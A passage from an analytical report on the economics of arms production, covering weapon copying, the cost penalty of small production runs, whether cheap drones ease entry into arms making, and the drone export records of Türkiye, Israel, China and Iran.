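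The export figures support Caverley better than the production figures do. The American share of major arms exports has risen, but the American share of the largest companies' arms revenue has fallen, even though weapons have not become simpler. Many states evidently keep buying from their own firms at a higher price. A monopoly is also hard to keep if another state has a home market big enough to pay for developing its own weapons, as China does.

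The theory also contains a tension, because controlling who gets a weapon can mean selling fewer of them. Congress barred all exports of the F-22, which protected its technology but meant that its development cost was spread over fewer than 200 aircraft. The United States instead shared the F-35 widely with allies and accepted less control.

### Can a latecomer copy its way in?

Gilli and Gilli argue that states could once avoid much of the fixed cost of advanced weapons by stealing or copying designs, but no longer can. In their account, a state gains from copying only if it can acquire the necessary industrial skills fairly easily and the inventor's knowledge spreads quickly. The growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions much harder to meet.

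In 1914 a car maker could move into aircraft engines because the machine tools and skills were similar, and Rolls-Royce delivered a very reliable one within a year of starting. Building a stealth aircraft today takes facilities and working practices that few civilian firms have. Three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its low visibility to radar. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), in The Diplomat, adds that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter like the F-35.

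Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one of them gets only a fraction of the knowledge. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States tried repeatedly to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, after most of the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left. It succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million, according to Gilli and Gilli.

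Gilli and Gilli's main test compares two attempts to copy a leading weapon. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and by 2018 had produced the J-20, which they judged inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably software. China had help from some fifty terabytes of data taken by its hackers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and from the wreckage of an F-117, an earlier American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015.

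Copying seems to have saved China only a modest amount, and the J-20 was not yet as good as the F-22. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the cost advantage at 14 to 20 per cent, although these estimates give 16 to 30 per cent.

Two cases can't establish much, and these two differ in more than the weapon. Germany in 1906 was already among the world's leading industrial powers, and Gilli and Gilli credit its success partly to Krupp's steel and to its chemical industry. China in the late 1990s was still fairly poor and had little experience with modern aircraft, so its slower progress might reflect where it started rather than how complex fighters had become. Japan is a useful check because it was rich and technologically advanced and had worked with American arms makers for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American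 F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce. This suggests that complexity matters even for a country with an excellent civilian industry.

China's progress since 2019 is the most serious challenge to their argument. According to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, China had around 50 technologically immature J-20s in 2020 and was building about 20 a year. By late 2025 it was reportedly building about 120 a year of the J-20A, an upgraded version that RUSI calls technologically mature. China had also flown two prototypes of a later generation of fighter. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, cites an estimate by Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist on Chinese military aviation, that China had received around 500 J-20s by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s. Roggeveen (2026), in *China's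 Military Is Now Leading*, argues that China has gone from imitator to leader in several military fields.

Engines are still a weak point for China. The J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 had engines from the older WS-10 series rather than the more powerful WS-15 meant for them. In *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (2026), Newdick writes that this could mean problems with the WS-15, or that China considers the later WS-10s good enough. It is unclear how many J-20As have the WS-15. Nobody outside China can say with much confidence how a J-20A would do against an F-22, as the two have never fought.

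Gilli and Gilli argued that China couldn't catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it would fail. This still looks right, since the J-20 took about two decades to enter service and several more years to mature. Complexity delayed China's entry into the front rank but didn't prevent it, because China could afford a slow and expensive development process. It probably does prevent entry for a state with a tenth of China's budget, at least for a weapon as complicated as a stealth fighter.

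### Did earlier new weapons change the leading producers?

The leading producers do change over a long enough period. Krause's introduction lists Liège and Venice among the main suppliers after the cannon arrived in Europe, and neither is a state today. It is less clear whether one new weapon can cause such a change within a few decades.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs enough money to buy or build it, and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Under this adoption-capacity theory, an innovation that is expensive but fits existing habits should favour states that are already rich and powerful, while one that is cheap but requires a major reorganisation gives newer or more flexible forces a better chance. States that can't adopt an innovation can instead counter it, form alliances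 or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's earlier dissertation.

The weak point of Horowitz's theory is that organisational capacity is hard to measure before the outcome is known. When studying which terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing, Horowitz used an organisation's age as a sign of rigidity. Gilli and Gilli replied on H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, that size would be a better measure. The theory is also limited as an explanation of arms production, because it covers who adopts a weapon, and a state can adopt one by importing it.

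**The dreadnought** shows how much that matters. When Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's own, so rivals could in principle start level. Germany had only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships, but by the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot about equally well. British ships hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and German ships with 2.3 per cent. Japan, whose navy had mostly British-built ships in 1905, commissioned two battleships in 1912–13 that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

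The new leading builders were states that could afford heavy industry and large fleets. Smaller powers bought their dreadnoughts abroad. Brazil ordered from British yards and Argentina from American ones, and neither became a major warship producer as a result. The Ottoman Empire had two battleships nearing completion in Britain in August 1914, and the British government seized both. Dreadnought production spread among the great powers within a few years, but other states depended on them for ships.

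**The submarine** is a closer parallel to the cheap drone, because early submarines were cheap, crude and capable of sinking very expensive ships. The strongest navies did not lead at first. France built one of the largest submarine fleets before the First World War, while Germany commissioned its first boat only in December 1906. Germany then built more than 300 during the war and sank about 5,000 merchant ships. Among other things, this required organisational change in Horowitz's sense, because Germany had to turn a navy designed for fleet battles into one that hunted merchant ships.

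That advantage didn't make Germany the dominant naval power. Britain and its allies responded with convoys and new anti-submarine weapons, and the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines after its defeat. Submarines also became harder to build. Until the Second World War, a builder mainly needed good diesel engines, welding and an efficient design. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union got information from a spy ring on how the United States made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. Today only six states operate nuclear-powered submarines, and all six had nuclear weapons before that.

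The submarine left some room for middle-sized producers. Germany has sold its diesel-electric Type 209 to more than a dozen navies, and submarines are still an important part of its exports. So a new type of weapon can give a state a lasting speciality without a dominant share of the arms trade.

**The guided missile** had a similar effect. Germany was the first to use long-range guided missiles on a large scale, with the V-1 and V-2 in 1944–45, but it lost the war, and the United States and the Soviet Union took its engineers and equipment. These two states, which had the largest military budgets, then led the field. Small forces soon found they could use missiles against much costlier targets. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and in 1982 a French-made Exocet fired by an Argentine aircraft fatally damaged the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield*.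 Egypt and Argentina had both adopted the new weapon successfully, but the Soviet Union and France earned the export income.

Navies kept large warships after these losses and added radars, interceptor missiles and decoys, which made the ships more expensive and gave established suppliers more to sell. France's Exocet and Israel's Gabriel became successful exports, but the United States and the Soviet Union remained the largest arms suppliers, partly because they sold their own missiles together with ships, aircraft and air defences.

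## Do cheap drones make it easier to become an arms producer?

Small drones and long-range one-way attack drones have made it easier to become an arms producer. States with modest budgets and companies new to defence now make both in large numbers. Large reusable drones are still hard to make well, and jet-powered combat drones are even harder. Even for the cheap types, big producers regain part of their advantage if jamming forces every maker to keep redesigning its drones.

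### The precise-mass argument

Michael Horowitz, who developed the adoption-capacity theory, has argued since 2024 that warfare has entered an age of "precise mass". Armed forces used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate, expensive ones. Horowitz argues that they can now have accurate weapons in large numbers, because commercial manufacturing, AI and easily available guidance have made accuracy cheap. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, expect great powers, minor powers and armed groups all to field such weapons in quantity. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that weak powers can get precise weapons much more easily than before. Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* extends the argument to production, saying that smaller states can increasingly build what only a great industrial nation once could.

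Horowitz and Kahn's main example is Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that they say costs $20,000–50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 km. The Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone that the Pentagon rushed to Ukraine in 2022, can cost $120,000 and flies less than 100 km, according to *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because the Pentagon meant such drones for short-range work. Still, Iran's official military budget is less than 1 per cent of the American one.

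Iran developed the Shahed-136 drone partly by copying. *UAVs* (2026), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, traces the design to a German drone that Israel produced as the Harpy. In the mid-2010s, an Iranian organisation that had started out refurbishing light helicopters copied the Harpy, then enlarged the copy and gave it a stronger engine to make the Shahed-136. Iran later passed the know-how to Russia, which builds its own version, the Geran-2.

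The United States has also copied the Shahed. Its military reverse-engineered the drone in 2024 for target practice and then decided to make it as a weapon, according to Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran* (2026). A small company in Arizona produces the American version, LUCAS, which US forces first used in combat against Iran in February 2026. LUCAS went from concept to readiness in about 18 months, while American weapons programmes take six years on average and China's stealth fighter took about two decades. This contrast fits Gilli and Gilli's account quite well, because they attributed the difficulty of copying weapons to complexity, and the Shahed is simple.

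Horowitz pushed for LUCAS as a Pentagon official, according to TWZ's *How America's Shahed-136 Clone Became An Indispensable Weapon Of War*, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. LUCAS is also weak evidence that cheap drones help new countries become arms producers. The company behind it was small, but it was based in the United States, which was already the world's largest arms producer.

### What a small producer pays extra

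Suppose a drone costs $5 million to design and $20,000 to build. The unit-cost formula then gives:

1,000 drones: $5 million ÷ 1,000 + $20,000 = $25,000 each

100,000 drones: $5 million ÷ 100,000 + $20,000 = $20,050 each

The small producer pays about 25 per cent more per drone. In the fighter example, a state that built 200 fighters paid 180 per cent more per aircraft than a state that built 2,000.

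The $20,000 building cost is at the low end of reported figures for the Shahed. The $5 million design cost is hypothetical, since reliable figures for cheap drones are scarce. The conclusion doesn't depend much on either number. At $35,000 per drone, a common estimate for the Shahed, the small producer's penalty falls to 14 per cent. The design would then have to cost about $65 million for the penalty to reach the 180 per cent of the fighter example.

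Entry is also cheaper in absolute terms. Designing and building 1,000 of these drones costs $25 million, while designing and building 200 fighters cost $56 billion. A government that makes its own drones pays about $5 million more than it would to import them at the large producer's cost. For fighters, the difference was $36 billion.

Low entry costs could create many new drone producers but few large exporters. If many states can make their own drones for slightly more than it costs to import them, fewer will need imports. A company whose drone many rivals can match will also struggle to charge much more than the drone costs to build, so it may never recover the cost of designing it.

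The formula leaves out the learning curve, which also favours large producers. If the building cost fell by 15 per cent with each doubling of output, the 100,000th drone would cost about a third as much as the 1,000th. Such a steep fall seems unlikely because drones use motors, batteries and electronics that commercial factories already make in bulk. But even a 5 per cent fall per doubling would make the 100,000th drone 29 per cent cheaper than the 1,000th.

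### Why sceptics expected drones to favour the strong

Gilli and Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that concerns about the spread of drones were greatly exaggerated. In their view, making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that firms can't easily borrow from other industries, and using them takes organisation and infrastructure that many armed forces lack. They tested this theory on loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

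The obstacles to using drones were clearest for large American ones. Gilli and Gilli wrote in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that one Reaper or Global Hawk needed 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. A military communication satellite programme cost billions of dollars, and even the United States lacked the satellite capacity to fly more than two Global Hawks at once over some regions. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in their account, learned to exploit them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they also argued that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat most drones of the time.

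In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three popular claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, that they help weak states catch up with strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. Their theory is that air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, because modern sensors and missiles let militaries destroy almost anything they can see. Drones should therefore do well only when their owner also has skilled crews, electronic warfare and ways of suppressing air defences. These are expensive, so drones should mostly help the side that is already stronger.

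Calcara and colleagues examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which other writers had treated as the best evidence of a drone revolution. In western Libya, the Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Its opponent had Russian-made air defences supplied by the United Arab Emirates. In November 2019 Türkiye sent the government air defence missiles and electronic warfare systems, which shot down the opponent's drones and jammed its air defences. The government could resume its drone strikes only after that.

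Azerbaijan, which won the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, had imported its drones from Türkiye and Israel. Armenia had made some of its own, but domestic production did it little good. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles and air defence systems, but Azerbaijan also spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia, and Türkiye supplied it with electronic warfare units, skilled operators and tactical advice. When about 400 Azerbaijani special forces attacked the city of Shusha, fog kept the drones away and the soldiers fought at close range.

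These findings are stronger evidence about who can use drones than about who can make them. Calcara and colleagues also limited their main analysis to **medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones**, which weigh more than 600 kg and can fly for many hours, so it offers much less guidance on whether a small state can make cheap one-way attack drones.

### What the fighting since 2022 has changed

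The sceptics were right about large drones. IISS found that air defences have sharply limited the use of MALE drones in Ukraine. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it first struck Iranian air defences, partly with small loitering munitions launched from inside Iran. Its crewed aircraft and MALE drones could then operate much more freely, although Israel still lost at least three Hermes 900s and two Herons. Calcara and colleagues would have expected this, since the drones worked as part of a well-equipped air force. Iran used its one-way attack drones and missiles on their own, and IISS judged that they largely failed against Israel in 2024 and 2025.

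Gilli and Gilli's claim about production has held up badly for loitering munitions, one of the three types they tested. Horowitz and Kahn report that Iran, Russia and Ukraine have produced tens of thousands to millions of drones a year since 2022. According to IISS, only about 10 per cent of the companies now making drones in Ukraine worked in the drone sector or a related one before 2022. Start-ups and volunteer groups make many of the small drones. But Ukraine already had an aircraft industry before the war, and larger firms, including the Soviet-era aircraft maker Antonov, designed and built many of its larger one-way attack drones.

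Drones' vulnerability to air defences also turned out to matter less than expected. Goxho (2026), in *No Monopoly Left*, contrasts the American Predator, which circled for hours before firing one missile, with the disposable drones that Russia and Ukraine use up like artillery shells. Ukraine can shoot down about 80 per cent of the Shaheds that Russia launches. At $35,000 per drone, Russia then spends about $175,000 for each one that gets through. A Tomahawk, the main American long-range cruise missile, costs about $2 million. It is a far better weapon with a larger warhead, but cheap drones can still be worth building even if most of them are shot down.

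Satellite links have also become easier to get. Ukraine has fitted Starlink terminals to some of its heavy drones, renting a connection that used to require a satellite programme. It still depends on an American company for the infrastructure.

The evidence on whether drones help weak states catch up is mixed. Calcara and colleagues reasoned that if drones did help, weaker states should rely on them more than stronger states do. Ukraine does use them to make up for its shortage of air power, and Iran relies heavily on the Shahed. But Russia, which is stronger than Ukraine, has embraced drones just as eagerly and aims to make up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day in 2026.

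Some of the current demand may also be temporary. According to IISS, FPV operators regularly point out that these small attack drones often miss, do modest damage and perform poorly in bad weather. The operators add that accurate artillery fire, where available, would often be faster, cheaper and more effective. If shells become plentiful, armies may want fewer drones, and some companies that entered the business during the war may not survive.

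### The cost of constant redesign

The calculation above assumes that one design lasts for the whole production run, which is often not the case in Ukraine. IISS describes a cycle in which one side finds a new way to jam the other's drones and the other responds, sometimes within days. New software can keep a drone useful for a while, but eventually its hardware is no longer adequate and a different model has to replace it.

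The fixed cost then recurs, and annual output matters more than total output:

Unit cost = (F × R) ÷ Q + v

F is now the cost of one design, R is the number of designs needed in a year, and Q is the number of drones built that year. The building cost, v, is unchanged. If jamming forces a complete redesign every three months, a $5 million design becomes a fixed cost of $20 million a year. In the third row below, the maker instead designs the drone once and upgrades it three times, at $1 million per upgrade.

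| Design work in one year | Fixed cost | Cost each at 1,000 a year | Cost each at 100,000 a year | Small producer's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design | $5 million | $25,000 | $20,050 | 25% |
| Four complete designs | $20 million | $40,000 | $20,200 | 98% |
| One design, three upgrades | $8 million | $28,000 | $20,080 | 39% |

With four complete designs a year, the small producer pays almost twice as much per drone as the large one. It would have to make about 4,000 drones a year to bring that extra cost back to roughly 25 per cent. Russia aims to make that many every four days, but a small country at peace may not want to buy so many. Stockpiling adds to the problem, because if half of a country's drones become obsolete in storage, each usable one has cost twice as much.

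The most expensive row probably doesn't describe Shahed-type drones well. IISS found that small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, can become obsolete fairly quickly. Large one-way attack drones are more like traditional weapons, because makers can upgrade the design instead of replacing it. Russia has kept the basic Shahed but fitted better antennas to resist jamming. FPV drones need replacing more often, but they are much simpler to redesign. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes Ukrainian drones as modular platforms to which makers add functions as needed. This should make frequent changes even cheaper.

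Redesign also makes it expensive to divide production among many firms. If fifty companies each make 2,000 drones a year and each pays for four designs of its own, every drone costs $30,000. One company making all 100,000 could build them for $20,200 each. Russia's more centralised industry has increased production faster than Ukraine's, and its drones are more standardised and vary less in quality. Ukrainians think central control holds back Russian innovation. But each side can often copy the other's ideas, so the more inventive side doesn't keep its lead for long.

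Fast redesign gives new companies one advantage over established ones, because experience with an old design quickly loses value. A start-up that talks to front-line crews every week may do better than a prime contractor on a six-year programme. That helps new companies more than new states, because few countries have a front line to learn from. Foreign makers have sent drones to Ukraine for combat testing, and some were of poor quality or unsuited to the conditions. Ukraine now requires drones to pass formal tests before they enter service.

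### From quadcopters to jets

The word "drone" covers weapons with very different entry costs. Horowitz and Kahn make this point themselves, and recommend sorting drones by the older weapon each one replaces or supplements and by how easily an armed force can afford to lose it. This table gives a rough version, using prices and makers mostly from IISS and from Horowitz and Kahn:

| Class | Older equivalent | Example of price | Who makes it |
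|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopters and FPV drones | Scouts, artillery | Usually well below the classes below | Many start-ups and volunteer groups in Ukraine; also Russia, Israel and others |
| Long-range one-way attack drones | Cruise missiles | $20,000–50,000 for a Shahed-136 | Iran, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the United States, Pakistan and others |
| MALE drones | Surveillance aircraft, attack helicopters | $499,000 to $5 million | United States, Israel, China and Türkiye; less capable ones from Iran |
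| Jet drones that fly with fighters | Crewed combat aircraft | No settled price | In development in the United States, China, South Korea, Türkiye and elsewhere |

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of the states and companies in each class, and partial counts mix the classes. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 34 African countries have bought more than 150 types of drone from 21 supplier countries since 1980. This suggests many states can sell a drone of some kind. But the count includes everything from small reconnaissance drones to large armed ones, and it doesn't show how many suppliers could produce them in quantity.

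Small drones are the easiest part of the arms market to enter. Snake Island Institute's *Def Tech by the Numbers* (2026) notes that strike drones with several rotors are usually much cheaper than fixed-wing ones and carry smaller warheads. They don't need a runway or a large airframe, and a workshop can assemble them from commercial parts. Assembly skills are widely available, though access to the parts is a separate problem.

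**Long-range one-way attack drones** take more industrial skill. Iran passed drone technology to Russia and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Russia mastered production of the Shahed-136, but the Houthis could make only simpler designs such as the Sammad. Quwa's *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China* lists Pakistan alongside Russia and the United States among the makers of Shahed-type drones, so the design is spreading. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) includes small drones that Ukrainian and South Korean firms unveiled as early as 2019, but unveiling a drone doesn't prove that the firm mass-produced or sold it.

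Established producers have also sometimes struggled to make drones in large numbers. Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* judges that existing American and European makers can't produce high-capability drones even in the thousands. Horowitz and Kahn think the United States could raise production of LUCAS within months if it invested enough. If they're right, large states can also enter the market quickly, and a small state that enters first may not keep its advantage.

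**Medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones** have spread more slowly. For many years only the United States, Israel and China offered mature designs, until Türkiye joined them. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, also counts Iran among the important new suppliers, but IISS considers Iran's MALE drones generally inferior to American, Israeli and Turkish ones. Iran still depends on foreign engines and can't easily get good sensors.

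Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates show that money alone isn't enough to become a major drone producer. IISS lists 13 selected projects to develop or build medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) or jet-powered drones in the two countries. Only one, the Saudi Haboob, is listed as "reportedly in service", and accounts conflict over whether Saudi Arabia ever put it into production. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's ten largest military spenders, so a shortage of money can't be the main reason. The newcomers are trying to buy the missing experience abroad. The Saudi company INTRA says its engineers alone developed its Samoom drone, but a Brazilian firm contributed to the design and a Belgian one supplied the engines.

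The Emirati projects suggest that entry is getting cheaper. The state-owned group EDGE planned to sell its Reach-S for $1.1 million, compared with $3.5–5 million for rival models. It then offered the Jeer, which has a similar payload but less endurance, for $499,000, and said it would replace the 100 Reach-S drones on order for the Emirati armed forces. The Jeer would undercut established makers by a wide margin if it performs as promised, but these are the seller's own prices for new drones, and it isn't clear how well the Jeer would do in combat.

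**Jet-powered combat drones** are the hardest class to enter. Some would fly beside crewed fighters and carry sensors, jammers or weapons for them. They need jet engines, secure communications and software that can work with a pilot at high speed, and they have to survive modern air defences. IISS reported in March 2026 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had them in service, so there is little evidence from the war about how well they work.

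EDGE showed a mock-up of its Jeniah combat drone in 2023 and projected four years of development. By 2025 it had tested only a small demonstrator, and the first flight had slipped to around 2028–29. The United States, China, South Korea and Türkiye, which IISS considers furthest along in developing such drones, all have their own fighter programmes. A newcomer would need much of the same expertise, as well as a fighter for the drone to work with, so production will probably remain limited to states that can already design combat aircraft.

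## Have Türkiye, Israel, China and Iran gained export share through drones?

Drones have helped Türkiye a good deal and Iran a little. They explain little of Israel's recent growth, and China sold many drones without gaining much share. The export shares below come from George and colleagues, and the last column gives the best available evidence on drones' share of each state's arms exports.

| State | Main drones sold | Share of world exports, 2016–20 | Share, 2021–25 | Drones' part in its exports |
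|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Bayraktar TB2, Akinci, Anka, Aksungur | 0.9% | 1.8% | About a fifth of export income in 2025 from one drone maker |
| Israel | Hermes, Heron, loitering munitions | 3.1% | 4.4% | 25% of contracts in 2022, 4% in 2025 |
| China | Wing Loong, CH series | 5.5% | 5.6% | No reliable figure |
| Iran | Shahed, Mohajer, Ababil | 0.1% | 0.3% | No reliable figure, but probably large |

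### Who sells the most drones?

The top-ranked country varies by dataset, mainly because the datasets count different things. The broadest is CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which covers military drones of every size and records 633 transfers between 1995 and 1 September 2023, including leases and gifts. JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds* gives the CNAS figures for loitering munitions. SIPRI's database covers only larger drones, and Small Wars Journal counts individual drones bought by African states.

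| What is counted | Period | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Armed-drone sales by China, Türkiye and the United States (CNAS) | 2018 to September 2023 | Türkiye 65%, China 26%, United States 8% |
| Loitering-munition transfers (CNAS) | 1995–2023 | Israel 22, Iran 17, United States 6, Poland 4 |
| Transfers of larger drones (SIPRI database) | 2001–23 | Israel 34%, United States 28%, Türkiye 14%, China 13%, Iran 4% |
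| Drones bought by African states (Small Wars Journal) | Since 1980 | China 587, Israel 325, Türkiye 291, United States 247 |

The CNAS figure in the first row, 65 per cent, is a share of only 69 sales, all by three countries. It leaves out Israel, Iran, unarmed drones and loitering munitions. It has probably led to the common mistake of treating 65 per cent as Türkiye's share of the whole market. For example, in *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert views, Tank writes that Turkish drones make up 65 per cent of the global military drone market.

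None of these counts measures money, and prices differ widely. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list from a British group that monitors armed drones, reports that Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per drone. Germany ordered eight SeaGuardians from the American company General Atomics for €1.9 billion, or nearly €240 million each. The German price may cover much more equipment and support, but the two deals count equally in a dataset of transfers. One American sale can therefore be worth as much as many Turkish ones.

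### Türkiye

Türkiye's best-known drone maker is Baykar, which belongs to the family of President Erdoğan's son-in-law. It delivered its first TB2 drones to the Turkish army in 2016. The TB2 became famous for its use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and CNAS credits much of the drone's success to that publicity and Baykar's quick deliveries. All six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 bought TB2s.

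Drone Wars counts 24 countries that have got their first armed MALE drones from Türkiye since the start of 2021. Another eight that already had such drones also bought Turkish ones. Poland bought 24 TB2s and Romania 18. Other buyers include Kenya, Kuwait, Albania and the Maldives. Several TB2 customers, among them Azerbaijan, Mali, Burkina Faso and Morocco, later bought Baykar's larger Akinci. Turkish Aerospace Industries, a separate company, has sold its Anka and Aksungur drones to countries such as Chad, Tunisia and Malaysia.

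Türkiye's total defence and aerospace exports rose from $2.3 billion in 2020 to $10.0 billion in 2025, according to *Türk savunma ve havacılık sanayisi ihracat başarısını kalıcılaştırdı*, a report by the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. They reached $8.05 billion in the first ten months of 2026, 20 per cent more than a year earlier, which puts the total for the twelve months to October at about $11.4 billion. The twelve-month total first passed $11 billion in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s defense industry hits new export threshold* (2026).

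Türkiye's export total for 2026 will depend heavily on December, when it made a quarter of its 2025 exports. It needs slightly under $2 billion in November and December to beat its 2025 record. It exported $3.3 billion in those two months of 2025, so a new record is likely.

Baykar exported $2.2 billion in 2025, or 22 per cent of Türkiye's defence and aerospace exports, according to a company statement in Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar*. SIPRI's estimate, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *SIPRI*, is slightly lower, at about $2.1 billion, which is 88 per cent of Baykar's $2.4 billion in arms revenue. Drones' share of Turkish exports must be somewhat higher than Baykar's, since Turkish Aerospace Industries also sells them and other Turkish firms make the guided bombs they carry. However, because the official total covers aerospace as well as defence, it may include some civilian goods, which would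 make it a poor measure of arms exports alone.

Turkish defense exports tripled from $3.2 billion in 2021 to $10.0 billion in 2025. The Jerusalem Post headline *Turkish defense exports triple to $10 billion fueled by drone sales* credits drones with the growth, but the drone maker Baykar accounted for at most about a third of it. Baykar exported $2.2 billion in 2025, and its contribution to the increase was smaller than that because it already had foreign customers in 2021.

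Baykar's share of the total also seems to be shrinking. Turkish exports grew by 49 per cent in 2025, while Baykar's arms revenue grew by 12 per cent. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because SIPRI adjusts company revenue for inflation, but that adjustment can't explain the whole gap. Aselsan, which makes military electronics, is a larger arms company than Baykar, with arms revenue of $4.3 billion. Anadolu Ajansı describes a sector that sells warships, land systems, missiles and ammunition as well as aircraft. Drones probably made Türkiye better known as a supplier, but most of its export income now comes from other products.

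### Israel

Israel sold drones abroad long before Türkiye did. SIPRI's database records 101 Israeli transfers of larger drones to 39 buyers between 2001 and 2023, more than for any other supplier. Germany operates the Heron TP, Thailand has ordered the Hermes 900, and India and Azerbaijan have also bought Israeli drones. Israel also began selling loitering munitions well before most countries wanted them.

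Israel's defence ministry breaks down new export contracts by type every year, which provides unusually good evidence of what the country's companies sell. The ministry's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023) covers 2022. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from its *For the Third Consecutive Year, Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* and its statement for 2024, and the latest are from its *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The dollar amounts for each type are approximate because they are calculated from the ministry's rounded percentages.

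| Year | New contracts | Drones | Missiles, rockets and air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | 25% ($3.1 billion) | 19% ($2.4 billion) |
| 2023 | Over $13 billion | 4% ($0.5 billion) | 36% ($4.7 billion) |
| 2024 | Over $14.7 billion | 1% ($0.1 billion) | 48% ($7.1 billion) |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | 4% ($0.8 billion) | 29% ($5.6 billion) |

Between 2022 and 2025, Israel's annual export contracts grew by $6.7 billion, while its drone contracts fell by about $2.4 billion. Missiles and air defence added roughly $3.2 billion. Observation and optical systems added $3.0 billion, rising from 10 to 22 per cent of the total. The drone share fell even as the war in Ukraine drew attention to drones, which suggests that they were not driving Israel's exports.

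The decline may look worse than it was, because 2022 was a record year for Israeli drone sales and a few very large deals can change the percentages. Contracts worth more than $100 million each made up almost half of that year's total contract value. Companies deliver over several years, so drones ordered in 2022 may have raised Israel's export share in 2021–25. The ministry may also count loitering munitions as missiles rather than drones, in which case the drone column is too low.

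Still, the contract data match SIPRI's emphasis on air defence, and Israel may now earn more from weapons that shoot down drones than from drones. Israel moved above the United Kingdom in SIPRI's ranking for the first time, even though the civilian death toll in Gaza made some governments more reluctant to buy Israeli arms.

### China

China began selling armed drones in large numbers in the 2010s, when American export rules kept many buyers from getting the Predator or Reaper. Its two main drone families are the Wing Loong, made by the aircraft group AVIC, and the CH (Caihong) series, made by the space and missile company CASC. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) notes that the Wing Loong 2 looks much like the Predator but is faster and carries more.

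CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, based on SIPRI's database, shows that China exported 181 drones to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, of which 163 could carry out strikes. The United Arab Emirates took 22 per cent, Saudi Arabia 19 per cent, Egypt 16 per cent and Pakistan 14 per cent. According to CNAS, China's drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Türkiye had overtaken it as the largest supplier.

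Some customers were disappointed with their Chinese drones. Drone Wars reports that Jordan put its six CH-4Bs up for sale, and that by 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with possibly only one working CH-4. Indonesia, which has six CH-4s, is now receiving twelve Turkish Ankas that may replace them. Pakistan, Nigeria and Algeria have ordered drones from both China and Türkiye. But China still has customers, including Iraq, which later bought the newer CH-5, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has been taking delivery of CH-4s since 2023.

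These sales did not raise China's share of world arms exports much, and the small rise that did occur hides a decline in most of its markets. Pakistan accounted for 2.8 per cent of world arms imports in 2016–20 and got 73 per cent of them from China. In 2021–25 it accounted for 4.2 per cent and got 80 per cent from China. Taking Pakistan out of China's share of world exports gives:

2016–20: 5.5 − (0.73 × 2.8) ≈ 3.5 per cent

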